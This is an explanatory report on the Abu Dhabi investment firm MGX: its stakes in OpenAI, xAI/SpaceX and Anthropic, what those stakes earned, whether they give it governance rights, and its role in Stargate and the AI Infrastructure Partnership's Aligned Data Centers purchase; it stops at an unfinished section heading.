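# MGX's stakes in OpenAI, xAI and AI infrastructure, and the influence they carry

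## What MGX is, what it has bought and what it has earned

MGX is an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It buys shares in artificial intelligence (AI) developers and invests in the chips and data centres that run their models. Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council established the firm in March 2024, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Its founding partners are Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund (which invests a state's money), and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the plan for the firm to 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and puts its target at more than $100 billion in assets.

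Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's National Security Adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi is MGX's chief executive and managing director. The heads of both founding partners, Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala and Peng Xiao of G42, attend its board meetings.

MGX has invested in more than the three model developers discussed here. It has bought into the data company Databricks, the chipmaker Altera, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs and the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States, and it co-owns data centres. It also put $2 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but the amounts MGX itself has put into OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic are not public.

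### A fund with other people's money

In early July 2026, MGX announced that its first fund open to outsiders, MGX Fund I, had raised $49 billion against a target of $45 billion. The fund had by then invested in 14 companies, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*. Dina (2026) pointed out in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that Abu Dhabi had never before relied on outside investors in this way. MGX has not named the investors. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by the financial journalist 卜 in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, they include regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds from around the world and other large institutions.

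Outside money changes whom MGX has to satisfy. A traditional Gulf sovereign fund mostly invests its government's money, and a government may accept a poor return in exchange for an alliance or a supply of chips. An outside investor such as a pension fund needs the return to pay pensions. Bloomberg's analysts, whom Reddy quotes in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, thought third-party capital would set MGX apart from the traditional funds and allow it to do larger deals. MGX also has a duty to return outside investors' money, and in October 2026 its board discussed using some of its existing holdings to give investors cash early, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). This gives MGX a reason to care about share prices and stock-market listings, whatever else it hopes to get from the companies.

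This discipline is only partial, because some of the "outside" money comes from other states' funds, MGX still draws on its Abu Dhabi backers, and the National Security Adviser still chairs the board. It is also not public which of the stakes below belong to Fund I and which to MGX's older money.

### How a funding round works

In a primary round, a company issues new shares and keeps the money. In a secondary sale, existing holders, often employees, sell their shares and the company receives nothing, so the purchase can make an investor richer but doesn't fund the company's research or data centres.

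Investors in a primary round normally submit terms, and the lead investor negotiates the valuation with the company. Several firms can share this role and call themselves co-leads. The title indicates that a firm helped set up the deal, but it is a poor guide to how much the firm invested, as OpenAI's early 2026 round shows below.

A "pre-money" valuation is the price that investors and the company agree on for the business before new money goes in. Adding the new money gives the "post-money" valuation, and an investor's percentage stake is the amount it invests divided by that figure. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment at $730 billion pre-money. More investors then joined, bringing the total to $122 billion. When the round closed on March 31, OpenAI (2026) gave the post-money valuation as $852 billion, the sum of $730 billion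 and $122 billion. Headlines often leave out which valuation they are using, and in rounds this large the two can differ by more than $100 billion.

### The stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

| Company | Date | Deal | Size of the whole deal | Valuation | MGX's role | MGX's own cheque public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | Primary | $6.6 billion | $157 billion post-money | Participant | No |
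| OpenAI | 2025 | Primary, in instalments | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion post-money | Participant | No |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Secondary | $6.6 billion | About $500 billion | Buyer | No |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | Primary | $122 billion | $852 billion post-money | Co-lead | No |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Primary | $11 billion at first close, $15 billion by November 12 | $1.25 trillion pre-money | In talks in October; final part unconfirmed | No |
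| xAI | December 2024 | Primary | $6 billion | Not published by xAI | Participant | No |
| xAI | January 2026 | Primary | $20 billion | Not published by xAI | Participant | No |
| SpaceX | Mid-2026 | Stock-market listing | About $85.7 billion | $1.77 trillion expected just before listing | Shareholder | No |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Primary | $30 billion | $380 billion | Co-lead | No; "hundreds of millions" under discussion |
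| Anthropic | May 2026 | Primary | $65 billion | $965 billion | Participant | No |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Stock-market listing | $81.3 billion | $83 a share | Bought more shares | No |

Bridge Middle East links MGX to OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, MGX's first known investment in the company. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) gives the size and valuation of that round and the next. In 2025 MGX's board endorsed what the Abu Dhabi Media Office called "an additional major investment" at the $300 billion valuation. That October, MGX bought shares in a $6.6 billion secondary sale alongside Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer and T. Rowe Price. OpenAI received none of the money, according to Wamda's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale*.

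The early 2026 round was the first in OpenAI for which MGX is on record as a co-lead, but MGX supplied only a small share of the money. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That left $12 billion of the $122 billion, more than $3 billion of which came from individuals who bought through banks. The remaining $9 billion or so came from MGX, its fellow co-leads Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price, and about twenty other institutions. A few days before the close, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) put this portion at about $10 billion. Either figure comes to little more than 1% of OpenAI, and MGX bought only part of that.

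MGX called the March 2026 deal its "fifth follow-on" in OpenAI, according to a state news agency report carried in Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). A follow-on is any purchase after an investor's first. If the October 2024 round was the first, the public record accounts for only three follow-ons: the 2025 round, the secondary sale and the March 2026 round. There are two possible explanations for the other two, both guesses. OpenAI collected the 2025 money in stages, so MGX may have paid into more than one and counted each separately. Fortune (2025) reported that $10 billion was available immediately in March of that year and another $8.3 billion in August at the same price. MGX could also have bought shares in sales that nobody announced.

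At the time of its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI asked its investors not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Financial Times and Wall Street Journal reports relayed by Arabian Business. MGX later funded both Anthropic and xAI.

MGX's early role in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is less well documented. xAI listed MGX among the participants when it announced its $6 billion round in December 2024, but Fortune (2026) names only Kingdom Holding, the Oman Investment Authority and the Qatar Investment Authority as that round's Gulf backers. Reddy notes that MGX announced its own participation in the $20 billion round of January 2026, and Fortune confirms it.

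SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the combined value at $1.25 trillion. Humain, a Saudi AI company that had also bought into xAI's January round, said its xAI holding had converted into SpaceX shares. MGX's presumably did too. SpaceX then went public and raised about $85.7 billion. In October, MGX's board discussed the firm's investment in SpaceX following the listing, but Al Bayan's wording leaves it unclear whether MGX had bought new shares or was reviewing the converted ones.

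Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at first refused money from the Gulf on national-security and moral grounds but later reversed its position, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round with D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund and Iconiq, according to EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio*. This is the only deal for which even a rough figure for MGX's own investment has surfaced. Two days before the news, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported talks over "hundreds of millions of dollars", though the amount was not yet settled. MGX joined the $65 billion round in May and bought again when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19.

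### The OpenAI round of late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI began seeking $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion. It presented the price as fixed and had not chosen a lead investor. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts this with the usual practice of letting a lead investor negotiate. MGX was discussing a joint investment by a syndicate of UAE funds, which might supply as much as $10 billion. BlackRock, the American asset manager, was also in talks.

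Some investors objected to the fixed price, and by October 22 OpenAI had cut it by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion. People familiar with the deal told CNBC that by then investors from the UAE were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm, and that OpenAI was also negotiating for computing capacity from the UAE. This account comes from press reports collected in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Those reports rest largely on unnamed sources and investor documents and do not identify the investors who objected, so nothing ties the lower price to MGX in particular.

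OpenAI took in a first $11 billion in November. CNBC reported on November 12 that the total had grown to $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That is half of what OpenAI set out to raise. How much of the $15 billion came from MGX is not public.

A calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the UAE funds supplied the full $10 billion under discussion and that the round reached $30 billion. The post-money valuation would be $1.28 trillion, and the funds' share would be

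$10 billion ÷ ($1,250 billion + $30 billion) = 0.78%,

or about 0.8% of OpenAI. This is an upper-end illustration and not a reported stake. Several funds would divide it, MGX among them, and it leaves out whatever MGX already owned. The price cut barely matters at this scale, since the same $10 billion at the original $1.4 trillion would have bought 0.7%.

### What the stakes have earned

For OpenAI one can work out how far the price of a share has risen, though not what MGX has made. New money raises a company's valuation without making the old shares worth more, so the right comparison sets each round's pre-money figure against the post-money figure of the round before. The $300 billion round included $40 billion of new cash, which makes its pre-money figure $260 billion. From October 2024 to November 2026 the chain runs

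(260 ÷ 157) × (730 ÷ 300) × (1,250 ÷ 852) ≈ 5.9.

A dollar that MGX invested in October 2024 would be worth up to $5.90 at the latest price, or less if OpenAI has since issued other shares, for example to staff. A dollar invested in March 2026 would be worth about $1.47. Outsiders can't calculate a total from these multiples without knowing how much MGX invested each time.

Anthropic is different because MGX has given a figure. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the close on November 19, when the shares stood at $97.17. Investors in the listing had paid $83 a share, according to *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 界面. "Unrealised" means that MGX still holds the shares and has collected no cash for them.

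A holding is worth its cost plus its gain, so MGX's stake in Anthropic must be worth more than $20 billion. Anthropic ended its first week of trading worth $1.6 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*), so MGX probably owns at least 1.2% of the company.

That is hard to reconcile with an investment of hundreds of millions. Anthropic's valuation rose about 4.2-fold between the February round and the end of that first week, so even $1 billion invested in February could have gained no more than about $3.2 billion. Shares bought in the May round could have gained two-thirds at most, and shares bought at the listing 17%. To make up the difference from the May round alone, MGX would have had to supply more than $25 billion of that round's $65 billion. Either MGX invested far more in February than Bloomberg described, or it already owned shares bought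 earlier at a lower price.

The second explanation has some support. Varghese writes that MGX already held Anthropic shares before February, and the spokesperson said buying across several rounds had given it an attractive average entry price. UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) also says Abu Dhabi's Mubadala invested in Anthropic in 2024, when the company was worth a small fraction of its current value. If some of those shares passed to MGX, they would easily explain a $20 billion gain, but such a transfer is conjecture. MGX's holding is now so large that a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would erase at least $2 billion of the gain.

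## Whether the shares give MGX a say in the companies

MGX has invested large sums but owns only a small percentage of each company. A holder of around 1% can't decide a shareholder vote, so any real say would have to come from rights that MGX negotiated separately. Investors in private companies often ask for a seat on the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves major decisions. Some settle for an observer, who attends board meetings and usually reads the same papers as the directors but has no vote. Others negotiate a veto over particular actions, such as a sale of the company. Investors most often ask for information rights, which entitle them to figures the public doesn't see, usually accounts and budgets.

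No known filing or press report shows that MGX has a director, a board observer or a veto at OpenAI, SpaceX or Anthropic. It could still have some of these, because private companies put such rights in investor agreements, or in side letters with a single investor, and needn't publish either. MGX probably had rights to financial information at all three companies at some point, but this is a guess based on how routinely large investors get them.

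### OpenAI

Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, so even a stake several times larger would not let MGX replace anyone on the board. Shareholders of a Delaware corporation normally vote on some other matters, such as mergers, but OpenAI doesn't publish a list of its shareholders, so MGX's portion of those votes is unknown.

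Microsoft got much more out of OpenAI, mainly by contract. It has invested more than $13 billion since 2019, according to Quartz (2026), and held about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring. Even that stake didn't let it appoint directors. It had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board for some months but gave up the position in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

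Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, however, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Microsoft has since lost some ground. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, but only up to a cap. The change followed a quarrel over a $50 billion cloud agreement between OpenAI and Amazon. Microsoft had considered suing both companies, according to a Financial Times report that Quartz relays. New share sales have diluted Microsoft as well. If it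 bought nothing in OpenAI's two 2026 rounds, and OpenAI issued no other shares, its 27% would have fallen to

27% × (730 ÷ 852) × (1,250 ÷ 1,265) ≈ 22.9%.

Even OpenAI's largest corporate backer depends on contracts for access to the technology, and has had to renegotiate them. No comparable licence between OpenAI and MGX is public.

### SpaceX

SpaceX had to disclose more when it listed in June 2026. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares ten. Elon Musk held 85.1% of all votes before the listing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class B holders alone elect five of the eight directors. All voting shareholders together elect the other three, so Musk decides those too.

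MGX doesn't appear among the directors, the holders of more than 5% of a voting class, or the named parties to SpaceX's 2020 agreement with its investors. The 5% threshold makes it possible to work out a ceiling. SpaceX had about 6,933 million Class A shares and 5,603 million Class B shares in May 2026. Suppose MGX owned no Class B shares and the full 5% of Class A, or 347 million shares. Its portion of the votes would have been

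347 ÷ (6,933 + 10 × 5,603) ≈ 0.55%.

MGX would have owned about 2.8% of SpaceX's shares. SpaceX's bylaws require shareholders to hold 3% to sue on the company's behalf, so MGX would have needed at least one other shareholder to join it. Mubadala, MGX's founding partner, is one of SpaceX's largest investors, according to The Circuit's *Gulf funds build future influence in backing Elon Musk’s ventures*, but like MGX, it isn't in the table of 5% holders.

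MGX's absence from these lists doesn't rule out a private arrangement. SpaceX had to describe its dealings only with directors, executives and holders above 5%, so it could leave out a side letter with a smaller investor. It also named only some of the parties to the 2020 agreement. SpaceX disclosed that Randy Glein of the venture firm DFJ Growth had been a board observer since 2009, but it did so in a biography published because Glein had become a director, and a current observer would not get one. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX had left out key details about the xAI merger.

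Any rights MGX once had at xAI may be gone, because investors' board seats and information rights usually end when a company lists. The 2020 agreement, as SpaceX describes it, fits this pattern, since it lets investors require SpaceX to register their shares for public sale.

### Anthropic

At Anthropic, outside shareholders have even less chance of choosing the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives that majority as four of seven. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on the other three seats and on most other matters. MGX bought ordinary shares at the listing, and holders of that class divide the remaining 49.9%.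 Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic but have no general vote.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two situations in which ordinary shareholders could gain influence. If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes. The special share also disappears once the co-founders' holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. In either case, the trust would still elect its four directors. On Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, only the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust.

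Anthropic gave a board seat to Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital in 2023, when Spark led a funding round. No report suggests that MGX received a seat for co-leading the February 2026 round.

### The legal reason to stay passive

MGX may not want such rights, because they could expose its stakes to review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that the Treasury chairs. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can always examine a deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2020 it can also examine some much smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. SpaceX is plainly such a business, because US arms-export rules cover its rockets. OpenAI and Anthropic probably are too, though that depends on the details of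 their technology and the data they hold.

A small stake in such a business falls under review if it gives the foreign investor any one of three things:

- a seat on the board, an observer seat, or the right to nominate someone to either;
- access to material non-public technical information, such as the know-how needed to develop a critical technology;
- a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or personal data, other than by voting shares.

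Financial information doesn't count as technical information, so an investor can own shares, vote them and read the quarterly accounts without meeting any of the three conditions. If the investor also takes an observer seat, CFIUS can review the deal, and for some export-controlled technologies the parties must notify the committee before they close. CFIUS can then impose conditions or recommend that the President order the investor to sell, as SpaceX warned its shareholders. MGX would be taking a large risk for an observer seat, because its chairman is a foreign government's national security adviser.

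The regulations exempt certain investors from a few close allies, which in 2025 included Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but not the UAE. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a fast-track process for investors from allied and partner countries, and in May the Treasury announced a "Known Investor" portal, where repeat investors could give CFIUS information before filing a deal. MGX looks like the kind of investor this scheme was meant for, but CFIUS keeps its files confidential, so outsiders wouldn't normally learn whether MGX had applied. A fast track shortens a review but doesn't change which rights bring a stake under review.

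### TikTok and the list of rivals

MGX takes board seats when a deal includes them. It owns 15% of the joint venture that has run TikTok's American business since January 2026, the same share as Oracle and the private equity firm Silver Lake. David Scott, an MGX executive, is one of the venture's seven directors. The venture is responsible for American users' data and for content moderation, so the seat gives MGX a real role in governing a politically sensitive company.

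MGX's board seat at TikTok suggests that it doesn't avoid governance on principle. But the deal was unusual. The US government had helped arrange it, so MGX faced little risk of an unwelcome review, and its 15% stake is far larger than any it appears to hold in an AI developer. TikTok also announced the director's name. If OpenAI or Anthropic had given MGX a seat, that would probably have become public too, although TikTok was under much more pressure to show who was in charge.

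OpenAI's 2024 request that its investors not back rivals such as xAI and Anthropic is a more ambiguous case. According to Windows Central, an unnamed source told the Financial Times that investors who received shares "can't commit to our competitors", but the agreement was not binding. MGX joined xAI's funding round about two months later.

In documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported on by Business Insider, chief executive Sam Altman later denied telling investors that the company would shut them out of future funding rounds if they backed a rival. He said OpenAI had told investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors.

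On this account, MGX had a second reason to stay passive at xAI and Anthropic, since a board seat at either could have ended its access to whatever information it was getting from OpenAI. But MGX may never have had confidential information to lose, or OpenAI may have stopped sharing it and MGX kept buying shares anyway. The public record doesn't show which is true. In any case, OpenAI imposed no lasting penalty, since it let MGX co-lead its round in March 2026, a month after MGX co-led Anthropic's.

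### Influence without any rights

An investor with no rights in a company can still have influence if the company hopes to raise more money from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in an internal memo about Gulf investment that Wired published in July 2025. He wanted the investments to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that the investors would gain no leverage. But "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give them "some soft power", he wrote, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, and make their other requests harder to resist. He proposed seeing how much money Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and refusing if investors made them.

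The memo is good evidence that informal leverage is possible, since Amodei had strong reason to play it down to staff. But he was making a prediction, months before MGX co-led a funding round. No public evidence shows that MGX has changed a decision at Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX through such leverage.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, with China as its main example. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* criticized the company's relationship with MGX, pointing out that the UAE bans political parties and has no free press, and that news reports and researchers have linked MGX's chairman to the surveillance of dissidents. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the outlet that Abu Dhabi's part-ownership made Anthropic's argument look more like "a cynical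 policy position" than sincere conviction.

Anthropic and G42 declined to comment, and MGX did not respond. The closest thing to a reply is Amodei's memo, in which he dismissed the charge of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache" and argued that it is hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

The Intercept's criticism is mainly about consistency, and it is fair on that point but weaker as evidence of influence. Anthropic had been warning about China well before MGX co-led a round, and Washington treats the UAE as a partner, so the policy paper's silence about the UAE need not be a result of soft power. The Intercept thought MGX's influence was probably limited because it had invested late and its stake was likely small. MGX later stated a $20 billion gain, which suggests the stake is bigger than The Intercept assumed, but the voting structure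 still gives MGX no say over the board.

MGX's soft power over a company depends on how easily the company could replace MGX's money, and Anthropic now could. Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $30 billion dependent on milestones, and Microsoft and Nvidia had earlier committed $5 billion and $10 billion, according to Nolan (2026). Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and Zinner estimates that it kept about $117 billion from the share sales. Together these sums are more than three times the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Its longer-term commitments are roughly $900 billion, so it may want large investors again, but it can now also sell shares to the public. SpaceX can do the same, and Musk's votes protect it from pressure by other shareholders.

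OpenAI is more exposed. It could once set conditions for its investors. techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* quotes a message in which Altman thought OpenAI had enough leverage to ask new investors for "a soft promise" not to fund competitors. In early 2026 it could still have managed without MGX, because Amazon alone had committed up to $50 billion. By the autumn OpenAI was cutting the price of its shares, and in mid-November its funding round was still only half full.

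The UAE funds' proposed $10 billion would have bought only about 0.8% of OpenAI, but it would have supplied a third of the money OpenAI was seeking. An investor supplying that much of the money can ask for more than a 0.8% stake would normally allow. OpenAI was also negotiating for computing capacity from the UAE at the time.

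## What MGX controls in Stargate and the data-centre partnerships

MGX owns too little of any AI developer to direct it. In infrastructure, MGX and its partners buy whole companies, which gives them more control. The owners of a data centre decide where to build, how to borrow, which tenants to accept and when to sell. They collect rent but have no claim on the models that tenants train there.

In November 2026, a Blackstone property fund agreed a $5 billion deal to buy 13 "powered shells" on two Amazon campuses, according to The Irish Times' *Blackstone Reit to buy Amazon data centres in $5bn deal* (2026). A powered shell is a finished building with an electricity supply and no computers. Blackstone will own the buildings, and the tenant normally installs and runs the computers.

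An AI developer can rent computing power from a cloud company instead of dealing directly with the data centre's owner. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, on Nvidia hardware in Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI is Oracle's customer there, so the building's owner may have no contract with OpenAI.

Lenders usually supply much of the construction money. If the project fails, they get paid before the owners and can normally take over the property. This makes them careful about who signs the lease. When OpenAI tried to build its own data centres, lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy company such as Oracle was the tenant, according to *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* in Tom's Hardware.

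The parties can also split these risks by contract. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI leased the campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia backed an Ohio project for OpenAI with a guarantee of up to $105 billion. But Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that the guarantee protects the value of the buildings and doesn't cover OpenAI's rent.

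### Stargate

Stargate began as a plan for OpenAI to own data centres jointly with its investors. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described "a new company" that would invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. The initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was to be chairman. The announcement gave MGX no role beyond funding.

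The company was also to have its own board and a new chief executive, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried in To Vima's *Tech Leaders Pledge Up to $500 Billion in AI Investment in U.S*. No known report names anyone who became chief executive or joined the board, though Son was named as the intended chairman.

MGX's promised sum has never been published separately. The Information reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would put in $19 billion each and that Oracle and MGX would put in $7 billion between them, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate*. OpenAI's $19 billion would have bought it 40% of the venture. At the same price, Oracle and MGX would together have owned

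40% × (7 ÷ 19) ≈ 15%.

SoftBank and OpenAI would have held about 80%, enough to outvote MGX on anything it hadn't negotiated a veto over. The four contributions total $45 billion, so the venture still needed $55 billion of the $100 billion for its first phase. SoftBank was to raise part of the $100 billion as debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

How much MGX paid into Stargate is unknown. Two days after the announcement, Axios wrote that Oracle and MGX had "contributed", but this may have meant only that they had made a commitment. A year later, *Inside OpenAI’s Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled* (Gardizy, 2026) reported that "Stargate now has no staff". The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* relays an account from people involved that the venture was not developing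 any data centres either.

After months of arguing over who would own the sites and control the computing systems, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank settled on separate two-company deals. Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts together and to share the cost of overruns. SoftBank's energy company became the developer and owner of a one-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, while OpenAI signed a long lease and kept control of the design. MGX doesn't appear in accounts of either deal.

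By late 2026 Stargate was a label for OpenAI's computing projects. In September 2025, SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025) was already calling it OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture, and OpenAI called Stargate an "umbrella", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI still said that month that it had secured more than 10 gigawatts under the Stargate name, ahead of its 2029 target, but its account of the partners and sites didn't mention MGX.

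Any shareholder rights MGX negotiated in January 2025 would apply only to the joint venture, which is dormant, and not to the Stargate sites, which have other owners. MGX would have power over a Stargate campus only if it had also invested in that campus or its owner. It may have done so privately. The 2025 announcement is not evidence that it did, although people still cite it as if MGX owned part of OpenAI's data centres.

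### The AI Infrastructure Partnership

MGX has a firmer position in the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), which has made an acquisition. BlackRock announced the partnership in September 2024 with Microsoft, MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), BlackRock's infrastructure arm. They planned to invest in data centres and the power plants to supply them, mostly in the United States and the rest in US partner countries. Nvidia offered technical advice.

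Nvidia and xAI joined the partnership in March 2025, when it took its present name (BlackRock, 2025). This put xAI in a venture with the backers of its main rival, OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI startup joins Microsoft-BlackRock US$30 billion AI fund* (2025) noted that Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and that a BlackRock executive sat on OpenAI's board. BlackRock later listed xAI as a technology partner, alongside Nvidia and Cisco. The Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek, a Singaporean state investor, were the large financial investors that joined after the founders.

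In most investment partnerships, a manager chooses the deals, and the investors can do little about a choice they dislike. The partners haven't published AIP's agreement, but BlackRock appears to be the manager. Its chief executive, Larry Fink, chairs AIP, and AIP shares a press officer with BlackRock and GIP. MGX's chief executive, Al Idrissi, is vice-chairman. That gives MGX a more senior position than it has at any AI developer, but it's unclear from the title alone whether he can block an investment.

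AIP wants to raise $30 billion of equity and use it to support up to $100 billion of investment, with debt making up the difference:

$100 billion − $30 billion = $70 billion of debt,

$100 billion ÷ $30 billion ≈ 3.3.

Whoever controls the equity therefore controls assets worth more than three times the cash put in, as long as the borrower keeps up its payments. If MGX supplied $5 billion of the $30 billion, it would own a sixth of the equity in a $100 billion portfolio, and the other investors could still outvote it on every building. The debt would also magnify its gains and losses. If the portfolio lost 10% of its value, or $10 billion, the debt would still be $70 billion and the equity would shrink by a third. A 30% fall would wipe out the equity. Lenders usually protect themselves well before that point by restricting the owners' control over new borrowing, payouts and property sales.

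### Aligned Data Centers

AIP's first purchase was Aligned Data Centers, a developer based in Dallas. In October 2025, AIP, MGX and GIP agreed to buy the whole company from Macquarie Asset Management's funds and their co-investors, and completed the deal on July 21, 2026. Macquarie first invested in 2018, when Aligned had two sites and 85 megawatts, according to Dina (2026), in *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal*. By the time of the sale, Aligned had 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts in the United States and Latin America. The 6.4 gigawatts includes both operating and planned capacity, so it overstates what the buyers can rent out today.

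The price of about $40 billion is an enterprise value, which includes a company's debts as well as its shares, so the buyers did not necessarily pay that much in cash. At the ratio of equity to debt that AIP planned for its whole portfolio, the purchase would have required $12 billion of equity and $28 billion of debt, but the actual split isn't public. At closing, the buyers committed another $5 billion to expand Aligned.

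MGX appears among the buyers twice, once under its own name and once through AIP, so it could hold a larger part of Aligned than its investment in AIP suggests. But Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) described GIP as leading the group, with MGX investing alongside. No known report gives MGX's percentage or lists Aligned's board members. Aligned Data Centers (2026) said only that its chief executive, Andrew Schaap, and his team would stay and that the company would keep its "operational independence". New owners often promise this, and day-to-day management can stay independent even when the owners approve the budget, the borrowing and the largest leases.

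The deal's completion depended on regulatory approvals, according to Aligned Data Centers' *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025). CFIUS may have reviewed the deal because MGX, a foreign state-backed firm, was helping to buy an entire American company. No review or conditions are public, but CFIUS could have required the buyers to keep MGX staff away from customers' sites, for example.

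In May 2026 MGX's board expected the contracted capacity of its portfolio companies to exceed 8 gigawatts by the end of the year, the newspaper Aletihad reported. This total covers companies in which MGX owns a stake, perhaps a small one in some cases, so MGX can't allocate all of it as it likes.

### Priority for Mistral, but not for MGX

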